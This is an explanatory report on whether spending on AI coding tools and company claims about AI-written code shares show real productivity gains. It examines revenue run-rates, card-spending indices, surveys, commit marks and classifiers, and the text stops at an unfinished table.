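# Do spending on AI coding tools and the share of code written by AI reflect real productivity gains?

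## How software is made, and what productivity means here

AI coding tools use a large language model, a system that produces text and code in response to a request, to write, change and test software. GitHub Copilot, the first that developers adopted widely, came out in June 2022. Companies now publish how much they spend on these tools and what share of their code AI writes. Executives and investors often take a rise in either figure as a sign that software teams get more done. They are sometimes right, depending on what happens between writing code and delivering working software to users, and on what counts as getting more done.

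### From a request to a release

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop rejects postcodes that contain a space. Someone describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the team's shared task list. A developer takes the issue and makes a branch, a separate copy of the code that the developer can change without affecting anyone else's work. The developer rewrites the lines that check postcodes and saves the change as a commit, a set of related edits that has a short description and can later be reversed. The same fix might take one commit or six, depending on the developer's habits.

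Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main code. GitHub, the site where a large part of the world's developers keep their code, describes the process in its guide *About pull requests*. Automated checks build the program, run its tests and scan it for security holes. Colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for corrections. Once the reviews and checks are satisfactory, someone merges the pull request, which adds the fix to the main code.

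The shop's customers may still see the old page. They get the fix only with a release, a version of the software that the company makes available to users. New code can go live on a website many times a day, while on a phone app it might take weeks.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) arrange these units in a hierarchy in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. Each level takes additional work on review, coordination and design decisions, so the number of lines can rise a lot while the number of releases barely changes. In their data on more than 100,000 developers, the gains from AI shrink at levels closer to release.

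### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete, the original form of Copilot, is at the bottom of the ladder. It reads the code around the developer's cursor and suggests the next few lines, which the developer accepts or ignores. For the postcode fault, it saves some typing, but the developer still has to find the right file and work out what is wrong.

In early 2025, vendors began selling coding agents that work beside the developer. The developer describes a bug in a sentence or two. The agent then searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. Meanwhile, the developer watches, approves changes, and decides what to keep.

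Agents can also work alone. In May 2025 GitHub began letting developers assign an issue to Copilot much as they would assign it to a colleague. The agent works on a remote machine and returns a pull request, which a person then reviews. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work alone or alongside a developer, so the difference is how closely the developer supervises, as Demirer and colleagues point out.

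According to Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, a podcast page about the company behind the AI code editor Cursor, more of Cursor's users now work with agents than with autocomplete. A commit used to mean that a person had spent some time on a change. Agents can produce commits and whole pull requests with nobody at the keyboard, so counts of either no longer reflect human effort as they once did.

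### Why agents use so many tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Vendors bill most AI use by the token. In a chat, the developer asks a question, the model reads it and answers, and the exchange is over.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and replies with an action, such as opening a file. The agent's software carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with the next action. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 50,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of about 1.3 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

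*FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens a coding agent used on real faults from public software projects. Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's smaller models, used an average of 3.7 million tokens per fault, and 98% of them were re-reads of stored context. Vendors charge less for stored text, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. On one fault, the agent needed 50 calls to the model and 2.70 million tokens. When the researchers made it first plan the repair on a simplified map of the program, it fixed the same fault with 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, about a fifth as many.

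In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software faults, four times each, and found that an agent's task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Two runs at the same fault could differ thirtyfold in token use, though a factor of two was more typical. Accuracy peaked at middling cost, and the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Those models date from 2025 and newer ones may waste less, but agents still work in the loop that drives total token use.

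Until June 2026, a Copilot customer could pay the same for a quick question as for a coding session of several hours (GitHub, 2026). GitHub then began charging by the token but did not meter autocomplete.

### What counts as productivity

Productivity is output divided by inputs, so it depends on which inputs are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two firms that each dig a mile of trench a day, one with ten people using hand tools and the other with two people and an excavator. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is five times higher at the second firm. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so total factor productivity, which includes inputs such as equipment as well as labour, is the same at both firms.

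When judging coding tools, productivity should mean useful output divided by the labour and other inputs used to produce it. Spending on AI is one of those inputs, just as the cost of an excavator is an input to digging.

Company announcements tend to run four quantities together:

- adoption: how many people use the tools
- spending: what the company pays for them
- activity: counts of what the work leaves behind, such as lines, commits and pull requests
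- useful output: software that does something a user wanted, and does it reliably

Productivity is useful output divided by inputs. Spending on AI coding tools is an input, so if it rises and nothing else changes, productivity falls.

An invented team of ten developers shows how much these can differ. Nine of them use an AI coding tool, and the team pays $200 per month for each. That is a realistic amount, since Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large organisations at $150 to $250 per developer per month.

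| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using an agent | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| AI bill for the month | $0 | $1,800 |
| Lines of code added | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| Commits | 300 | 450 |
| Merged pull requests | 100 | 160 |
| Finished fixes and features that reached users | 20 | 20 |
| Hours worked | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Finished items per 100 hours | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The agents wrote longer code for the same jobs and split the work across more pull requests. The time developers saved on typing went into reading and correcting that code. The company could truthfully announce 90% adoption and 60% more merged pull requests, but labour productivity has not changed. If an hour of work costs $100, each finished item cost $8,000 in January and $8,090 in June, so with the AI bill included, productivity fell by about 1%.

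If the team had finished 22 items in June instead, the cost per item would have dropped to about $7,350, a real gain of some 9%. The first five rows of the table could still have been exactly the same, so no one could tell from adoption, spending and activity whether the gain had happened.

Even a count of finished items is an imperfect measure of productivity, since one feature may matter a hundred times more than another. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues described the difficulty of measuring productivity in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, before AI coding tools existed. A lot of code may not be good code, good code may not give customers anything they value, and a feature that customers love may not help the business. They advise against ever using activity counts in isolation and recommend at least three measures of different kinds, one of them a survey of developers.

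Despite that advice, the vendor Cursor publishes a "Productivity Index" that measures only activity. Its two components are AI edits per developer and the median size of a pull request. During 2026 the edits nearly tripled and the median size more than doubled, which the company presents as evidence that developers are shipping more. But the invented team above would score well on edits too, and a pull request can be large because its code is longer than necessary.

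### What researchers measure, and how to compare it

Academic studies have a related problem, which is that they measure productivity in many different ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants published since 2023. The papers used 187 different markers, or signs, of productivity or something close to it, and a single study typically used five.

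Even time, the most common category, is measured in different ways. Some studies time the task and report seconds, hours or a percentage change. Others ask developers to rate how much faster they felt, or interview them. Some cover a whole task and others only part of it. Survey wording can also make answers ambiguous. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have slowed down.

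Wittig and colleagues therefore compared only the direction of the results. Of 167 findings in the 27 papers that set out to study productivity, 63% were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative. Findings based on developers' perceptions were positive 71% of the time, compared with 55% for objective measures. The tally counts small and large gains equally, and some papers contribute several findings, so it is a rough guide to the literature and does not estimate how much AI helps.

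If one study reports a 30% gain and another reports none, they may not disagree, because one may have counted commits and the other timed tasks. Averaging those two results would give a meaningless number. A fair comparison needs the same marker, measured the same way, with similar developers, tasks and tools. That similarity is hard to check from the published papers, because 12 of the 27 did not discuss any outside factor, such as the developers' experience, that might have affected their productivity results.

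A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. Researchers usually calculate it so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. When the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran experiments that randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. When some of the same developers took part again later that year, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The later data suggest a speed-up but don't rule out a small slowdown.

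A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In METR's later experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. The experiment was therefore missing tasks where AI helps most, and METR concludes that its estimate probably understates the gain. The confidence interval does not account for these missing tasks, because it only covers chance variation. Selection can also make AI look more helpful than it is, for instance when a company compares its most enthusiastic early users with everyone else and those users were already faster.

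### The order of checking

The easiest checks come first, because a claim that fails one is rarely worth checking further. For example, if a figure counts only lines of code, there is little point in arguing about its confidence interval.

1. Settle which quantity the figure measures: adoption, spending, activity or useful output. For a spending figure, find out what the bill includes and which period it covers. For a share of code, find out what it is a share of, and how the company decides that AI wrote something.
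2. Ask what the comparison is. A rise over last year has many possible causes. A control group, meaning people or tasks without AI, removes a lot of them, provided the study did not lose the people or tasks that matter most. The confidence interval belongs at this step.
3. Follow the gain up the ladder, from code to merged pull requests to releases that people use.
4. Check the quality of what arrived, including faults that surface later and the time spent repairing them.
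5. Set the remaining gain against the full bill, with the hours that went into reviewing the agents' work.
6. Look at company profits and national statistics last, since so much besides coding tools moves them.

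## How spending on AI coding tools and agents is counted

No single register records what companies pay for AI coding tools. The figures in the news come from the companies that sell the tools, a payment-card company that sees its own customers' bills, government surveys, and analysts who estimate undisclosed spending. These figures can differ widely. In October 2026, spending on Anthropic's models grew by 14% on one count and by 0.5% on another, and both were probably right.

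### Vendors' revenue

Vendors often announce run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Recognised revenue is what a company earned, under standard accounting rules, from services it delivered during a past period. When sales grow fast, run-rate revenue is much higher than recognised revenue. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the company recognised $4.6 billion of revenue that year, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

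*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the run-rate formula that Anthropic gave in its filing for a stock-market listing. The company multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, then adds the two. A vendor using this formula that collected $1 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $200 million in monthly subscriptions would report a run-rate of $15.4 billion, even if it had started business that month.

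Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so most of its run-rate depends on those 28 days, and one customer's unusual spending in a month can change it. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the company's announcements, cites a consultant who told the news site Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit its employees' usage. Scaled up to a year, that spending comes to $6 billion of run-rate.

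Anthropic announced a run-rate of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that documents seen by Bloomberg put it above $65 billion by July. The company's filing gives about $81 billion for 31 October, and Ehsan works back from that to about $71 billion for 30 September. The table shows these figures beside quarterly recognised revenue, multiplied by four to give a yearly rate.

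| Quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue | Multiplied by four | Run-rates from the same months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73bn | $18.9bn | $14bn (February) |
| April to June | $11.56bn | $46.2bn | $30bn (early April), $47bn (May) |
| July to September | $16.96bn | $67.8bn | $65bn (July), $71bn (end of September) |

The July and September run-rates average $68 billion, and third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives the same amount. The match is reassuring, but no outsider has fully checked either figure. The quarterly accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and the run-rate is based on internal data.

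The run-rate seems to be a fair account of the latest month, but it is a mistake to read it as a year's sales. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Three more months at October's pace would add about $20 billion, bringing the year's total to a little over $53 billion, far below the October run-rate of $81 billion. Changes in run-rate are annualised too, so the $10 billion jump in October means that customers spent roughly $0.8 billion more that month than the month before.

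Anthropic warns investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, and that the run-rate figure can include money from customers it later finds in breach of its usage policies. Sacra quotes the company's estimate that customers who broke its policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could lose that revenue, about $2 billion, if it enforced its rules.

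None of these totals separates coding from other uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In February, Anthropic reported that the run-rate of its coding agent, Claude Code, was above $2.5 billion and had doubled since 1 January, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. That was about 18% of the company's $14 billion total at the time. The percentage is a poor guide to coding's share today, because the company's total has since grown almost sixfold. It understated coding's share even then, because many developers use Claude through other companies' tools, and their payments are counted in the other 82%.

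Revenue is some evidence of usefulness, because customers can stop paying for a tool that doesn't help them. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. Some of them very likely benefited. But a manager might renew because competitors have, or because nobody in the company has measured the result. A bill nine times as large also requires a much larger gain to justify it.

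### Double counting

Adding up several vendors' revenues overstates what customers pay. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Its code editor lets developers choose among several companies' models, so part of that money goes to Anthropic and other model makers, which also count it as revenue.

Suppose an online shop pays Cursor $100 for a month of agent use, and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 for the tokens. Cursor reports $100 of revenue and Anthropic reports $60. Adding the two gives $160, although the shop spent only $100. To avoid counting the $60 twice, an estimate can include only what the final customer paid, or it can add up each company's sales minus what it paid the others, which here gives $40 for Cursor and $60 for Anthropic.

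The size of the overlap also changes over time. Cursor now offers its own model, Composer 2.5, built on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets others download and modify. If a developer switches from Claude to Composer inside Cursor, Anthropic's revenue falls but Cursor's may not change, and the developer may be doing as much work with AI as before.

Customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic directly. Anthropic counts sales through these cloud partners in full, before the partner takes its share, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the partner also records its share as revenue, some of the same dollars are counted twice. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Ehsan notes that some of the money they invest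 comes back to them as cloud spending. A total for "AI spending" that includes cloud revenue can therefore rise without any software team buying more.

### Card payments and the Ramp AI Index

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software to American businesses. Its economists use payments made through Ramp to build the Ramp AI Index, a monthly measure of how many Ramp customers pay for AI and how much they spend. The index is some of the best evidence available because it doesn't rely on people remembering or guessing what they paid.

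The index covers only Ramp's customers, which people who quote it tend to forget. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the index, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by stating that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. The title of the bank's own data series is more careful and refers to adoption by "Ramp Businesses". The bank's economists also note that the index misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively businesses use what they pay for.

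Ramp's data on how much firms spend are more revealing than its adoption rate. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the median among the top 1% of firms was $10,200, or 625 times as much. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, adds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of those heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

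Spending is so uneven that the average can be far from what any firm spends. If 99 of 100 equal-sized firms spend $16.32 per employee and the other spends $10,200, the average is $118 per employee, about seven times what nearly all of them spend.

The top figure, $10,200 a month, is more than 40 times the average cost of Claude Code per developer. A few engineers may run enough agents to spend that much, but a more likely explanation for much of it is that some of these firms buy tokens to run products they sell, such as a chatbot, and have few employees to divide the bill by. Spending on those products doesn't show how productive the firms' own developers are.

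| AI spending per employee in the month | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm in the top 1% | $7,400 | $10,200 |
| Firms in the top 10% | about $650 | $801 |
| Median firm overall | $11.95 | $16.32 |

The July figures are from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). Most of the growth over the three months came before October. The changes Kharazian gives for October imply that all three rows grew by roughly 11% to 14% a month between July and September. In October the top 1% grew 9%, the median firm grew 6%, and the top 10% barely grew. Total AI spending across Ramp's customers rose 1.65%.

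Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but their spending has fallen from its summer high. Customer support has offset some of the decline, rising from 0.8% of assigned spending in June to 13.3% in October. Total AI spending is still rising, so anyone who uses it as a proxy for spending on coding would miss the shift away from coding.

Anthropic's run-rate grew about 14% in October, while Ramp's customers spent just 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens. The two counts cover almost the same period, so timing explains little of the gap. Differences in coverage probably explain most of it. Anthropic sells worldwide, to consumers as well as businesses, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Ramp's data covers American businesses that use its cards and software, and may miss Claude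 when a firm buys it as part of a larger cloud bill. Ramp's number is the better measure of whether ordinary American companies are buying more, while Anthropic's is better for total demand.

### Falling prices

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, and in 2026 price fell while quantity rose. Ramp found that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell 21% in a single month. At $10 per million tokens, a company spending $1,000 a month would buy 100 million tokens. After a 21% fall in price, the same $1,000 would buy about 127 million, so the company's use of AI would rise 27% with no change in its spending.

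Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the same usage would have produced a rise of about $6 billion without the cuts and discounts.

Token counts aren't a safe replacement for dollars, though. The average price per token can fall because a vendor cut its prices, because customers moved to cheaper models, or because their agents ran for longer, since longer runs include more cheap re-reads of stored text. If Ramp's average includes those re-reads, part of the fall could come from agents repeating their loop more times, which isn't evidence of better work.

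Spending can also rise while the use of AI stays flat. Sacra lists prices of $2 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, and output prices differ by the same ratio. A team that moves all its work from Sonnet to Fable pays five times as much for the same number of tokens. The team may well get better code or need fewer attempts, but the bill doesn't show this.

Buyers do push back on price. PYMNTS reports that a month after its release, Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Kharazian read this as a sign of an upper limit on what businesses would pay for AI. That limit may be rising, since the most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier.

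### Do agents work at weekends?

If agents worked without people, businesses could spend more on AI to get output that takes almost no employee time. Ramp's economists looked for signs of this by examining which days of the week businesses use tokens.

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% share for ordinary card transactions. Independent agents should use plenty of tokens on Sundays because they can work every day, so Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

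Ramp's data support part of this. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday would get one-seventh of the tokens, or 14.3%, but it gets 6.3%. If some tokens came from agents that run at a constant pace every day and the rest came from people who never work on Sundays, the agents would account for 44% of all tokens (6.3 divided by 14.3). People do work on some Sundays, so the agents' real share must be lower. It would be about 29% if 3% of human-led use fell on a Sunday, and zero if that figure were 6.5%, as it is for card transactions.

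That claim is narrower than the one about supervision. A developer might hand an agent a task on Tuesday evening and merge the result the next morning after a quick look. Nobody supervised the agent overnight, but its tokens count as weekday use. One of Kharazian's readers also pointed out in the comments that support tickets arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that answered every one of them alone would still be idle on Sundays. This problem is more than theoretical, because customer support was the fastest-growing category in Ramp's spending data over the summer.

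The falling share is even weaker evidence, because Sunday use must have gone up, only more slowly than weekday use. For Sunday use to have fallen, total token use would have had to grow by less than 56% in three quarters, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about eightfold in that time while prices were dropping. Weekday use may have grown faster because the early heavy users included founders and enthusiasts who code at weekends, while the companies that joined later keep office hours.

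A better test would use records of individual sessions showing who or what started each one, how long it ran with nobody involved, and whether a person checked the result before using it. Even token use by hour of the day would help, since it would reveal agents that work overnight.

### Surveys of businesses

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, while in Ramp's data 56.8% of businesses paid for it in October. The two figures measure different things in different groups of firms, so they don't contradict each other.

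The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups, with new results every two weeks. The sample covers nearly the whole economy outside farming, including many small restaurants, builders and repair shops. Ramp's customers have chosen a young financial technology company to handle their expenses, so they are probably quicker to buy new software of any kind than the typical business in the Census sample.

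The measured rate of AI adoption depends heavily on the mix of industries in the sample. According to the FRED Blog, adoption in Ramp's data is highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and lowest in accommodation and food services. If 70% of software firms and 20% of restaurants pay for AI, for example, adoption is 45% in a sample split equally between them. It is 22.5% in an economy where 5% of firms are software firms and the rest are restaurants, even though adoption within each industry is the same.

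Ramp and the Census Bureau also define adoption differently. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it pays an AI company anything, even for one forgotten subscription. The Census Bureau asks someone at the firm whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks, and that person may not know what colleagues do. But respondents can also count free tools and AI features in software they already had, which Ramp cannot see. That should raise the Census figure, so the difference in who gets counted must be large enough to outweigh it.

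Survey wording can affect how much AI use is reported. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share answering yes jumped. Part of the growth in any chart that spans the change comes from the new wording.

Neither measure captures how much a firm uses AI. A bakery that pays $20 a month for a chatbot and a start-up that spends $10,200 per employee on AI each count as one adopter. An adoption rate measures how widely AI has spread, so it can't substitute for data on AI spending, let alone spending on coding tools.

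### Analysts' estimates

Analysts estimate figures that the other sources leave out, sometimes accurately. Sacra put Anthropic's run-rate at $80 billion for the end of October, and the company's own figure was $81 billion. But the summary at the top of Sacra's page labels the $80 billion as "Revenue" for 2026, and anyone who copied that would overstate the year's sales by tens of billions. When analysts estimate something that no company discloses, such as the current revenue of a single coding tool, there is no later filing to correct the estimate.

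Who makes the estimate also matters. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and gains when the company looks dominant. The survey put Anthropic at 40% of companies' spending on AI models and 54% of their spending on models for coding. These figures could still be right, but they need support from a source without a stake in Anthropic.

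Respondents to such a survey may also count the same spending differently, whoever runs it. A manager whose developers use Claude inside Cursor gets one invoice, from Cursor. If asked how much the company spends on Anthropic's models, the manager could reasonably report the whole invoice, an estimate of Anthropic's share, or nothing.

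## What it means to say that AI wrote a share of the code

Code share is the percentage of a company's code that the company says AI wrote. It seems closer to the work than spending on AI tools does, but it depends on what the company counts as code and what it counts as written by AI. In 2026, people at Anthropic put the company's share at over 80%, over 90% and close to 100%, and all three may have been right.

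### What the companies have said

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). "New code" could mean characters, lines or commits, counted either in the AI's first draft or after engineers corrected it. Developers also moved from autocomplete to agents over those two years. If Google began counting code written by agents, some of the rise comes from that change in method.

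Pichai also described a complex code migration that Google finished six times faster than it could have a year earlier, according to *Google CEO says 75% of new code is AI generated*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com. This is one hand-picked example, but it concerns finished work, unlike the 75% figure.

The same article gives 65% as the AI share of new code at Snap, and reports that Meta's target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Meta's target is a share of engineers, although Semafor treats it as similar to Google's 75%. If all engineers commit the same amount of code, Meta could reach its target with AI involved in about 49% of its code (65% of 75%). *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta's performance reviews also depend partly on how much AI employees use. Engineers there therefore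 have a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

Landymore puts the AI-written share of code at around a quarter for both Microsoft and Google. Google had announced 75% days earlier, so the Microsoft figure may also be out of date. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in April that the company's models were "authoring or co-authoring" about the same share of code as at Anthropic, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. "Co-authoring" could include a change in which the AI wrote two lines out of a hundred.

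Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90% if it includes scripts and experimental code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, has said "pretty much 100 percent".

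Counting scripts can change the share even more. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed a claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood estimated that AI was then writing about 50% of merged lines, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts.

The latest figure is that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported by the *Coding Agents Index*, Amplifying's tracker of coding agents. Headlines can change what the percentage refers to. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies the 90% to the code of Claude itself, which is only part of what Anthropic's engineers write.

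### What the share leaves out

Anthropic also publishes how much code its engineers merge, which provides a check on AI's share. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If AI's share were exactly 80%, people would be writing the other 20%, or 1.6 times as much as in 2024. That is hard to believe at a company where one employee reported having written no code for about five months. If people were writing no more than before, AI's share had to be at least 87.5%, which is consistent with the reported "more than 80%".

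By the third quarter, code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief that the Chinese financial site labels as AI-generated. The figure needs a better source. If it is right, and people still wrote no more code than in 2024, AI's share was at least 98%. The volume of code would have grown more than fivefold in a quarter while the minimum share rose by only about ten percentage points, so once AI writes most of the code, its share is a very poor measure of how much code there is.

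The volume of code is a poor guide to useful work too. Anthropic calls its own eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Editor logs

A code editor can record every suggestion that an autocomplete tool makes, whether the developer accepts it, and how many characters it contains. To calculate AI's share of the code, a company divides the number of accepted characters by the total number of accepted and typed characters.

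Suppose a developer accepts an AI suggestion of 600 characters, deletes 400 of them and types 200 new ones. In the editor's log, 600 of 800 characters count as AI-written, or 75%. In the saved file, AI wrote 200 of 400 characters, or 50%. Logs overstate AI's share when developers accept code and then rewrite it, and understate it when developers paste code from a chat window or use an agent that runs outside the editor.

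Outsiders rarely have another way to check the figure, because autocomplete leaves no trace in the finished code (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Much?*). Companies sometimes publish an acceptance rate, the percentage of suggestions that developers accept, which is easy to mistake for a code share. An earlier version of *Agentic Much?* cites figures for CodeCompose, Meta's in-house coding assistant. Developers accepted 22% of its suggestions, but it produced 8% of the company's code.

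### Co-author lines

Many agents can make their own commits. When they do, they often add a line to the commit message that begins with "Co-authored-by" and gives the agent's name. Anyone who can read the project's history can search for that line and count the commits that have it.

The line applies to the whole commit, however little the agent did. If a developer wrote 300 lines by hand, asked an agent to fix two of them and committed the result, all 300 would count as AI-assisted. Pull requests can have the same problem. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, counts a pull request as agent-generated if an agent opened it or made any of its commits, even one out of twenty.

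Marks also go missing, because a team can turn the line off in the agent's settings, and many teams use a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can remove the line. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) used 7.8 million commits that named Claude as co-author. It took each developer's first such commit as the date they started using Claude Code, and allowed a month's leeway because the mark tends to appear slightly late.

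Their results also give a hint of how much AI use goes unmarked. Before their first marked commit, developers worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages. In the month of that commit, they worked in 2.5 more. About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu removed every commit that named Claude, which they take as evidence that the increase isn't just the agent's own output. But developers may have had unmarked AI help with the unfamiliar languages in some of the remaining commits.

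The share also depends on whether commits or lines are counted. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than commits by people alone. If half of a project's commits are marked as agent-assisted, those commits probably contain more than half of its new lines.

### Files left in the project

Using agents also leaves files in a project. Claude Code reads instructions about the project from a file called CLAUDE.md, and several other agents use one called AGENTS.md. Teams usually save these files with the code so that everyone's agents follow the same rules.

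Robbes and colleagues looked for such files, and for marked commits, in 128,018 projects on GitHub. On 21 February 2026, files alone identified 12.08% of the projects as using agents, and adding commit marks raised the estimate to 22.20%, with a high estimate of 28.66%. By the end of May the range had risen to between 31.63% and 38.23%. Their hand checks found false matches in only 0.25% to 2% of cases, according to Amplifying's *Methodology*, so these add little to the total. The estimates are probably too low, because they miss projects that hide their marks or whose developers use only autocomplete.

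The study's 22% to 29% measures adoption, not the share of code that AI wrote. A project counts whether an agent wrote one commit or nearly all of them, and an instruction file can remain after a team loses interest in the tool.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns to sort examples into groups. After training on enough functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) written by people and by AI, it can estimate whether a person or AI wrote a new one. Classifiers don't need logs or marks, so they can detect AI-written code from autocomplete and chat windows that the other methods miss.

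Classifiers that detect AI-written code still make mistakes, and whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's share depends on the true share. For example, a classifier might wrongly label 5% of human functions as AI-written and miss 10% of AI functions.

- If AI really wrote 20% of the functions, it reports 22%: 18 points from AI functions it caught and 4 from human functions it mislabelled.
- If AI wrote 80%, it reports 73%.

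Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but those rates change because new models write differently from the ones in the training examples and developers edit AI-generated code.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, with other countries catching up. The estimate comes from a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions and applied to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. The data are older than the company figures above, cover only Python, and come from public GitHub projects, which aren't typical of the code inside companies.

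Daniotti and colleagues also estimated the effect on output, which few company announcements do. They found that AI use raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. If the 29% of functions written by AI had all been additional to what people would have written anyway, there would have been about 41% more functions (29 divided by 71). Functions and contributions are different units, but that alone doesn't explain so large a gap. Most of the AI-written functions probably replaced ones that developers would have typed themselves.

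Replacement can still save time, but this measure captures the saving only if developers use that time to write more public code. The 3.6% could therefore understate the productivity gain. It could also overstate the gain, because it counts contributions, which may not be useful to anyone. Experienced developers benefited, while early-career developers showed no significant gain.

### Weekly counts of marked pull requests

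Amplifying counts public pull requests on GitHub that carry an agent's mark. The June figures below are from its *Coding Agents*, the August ones from *Coding Agents Index* and the November ones from *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026).

| Marked pull requests in a week | June 2026 | August 2026 | Week of 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
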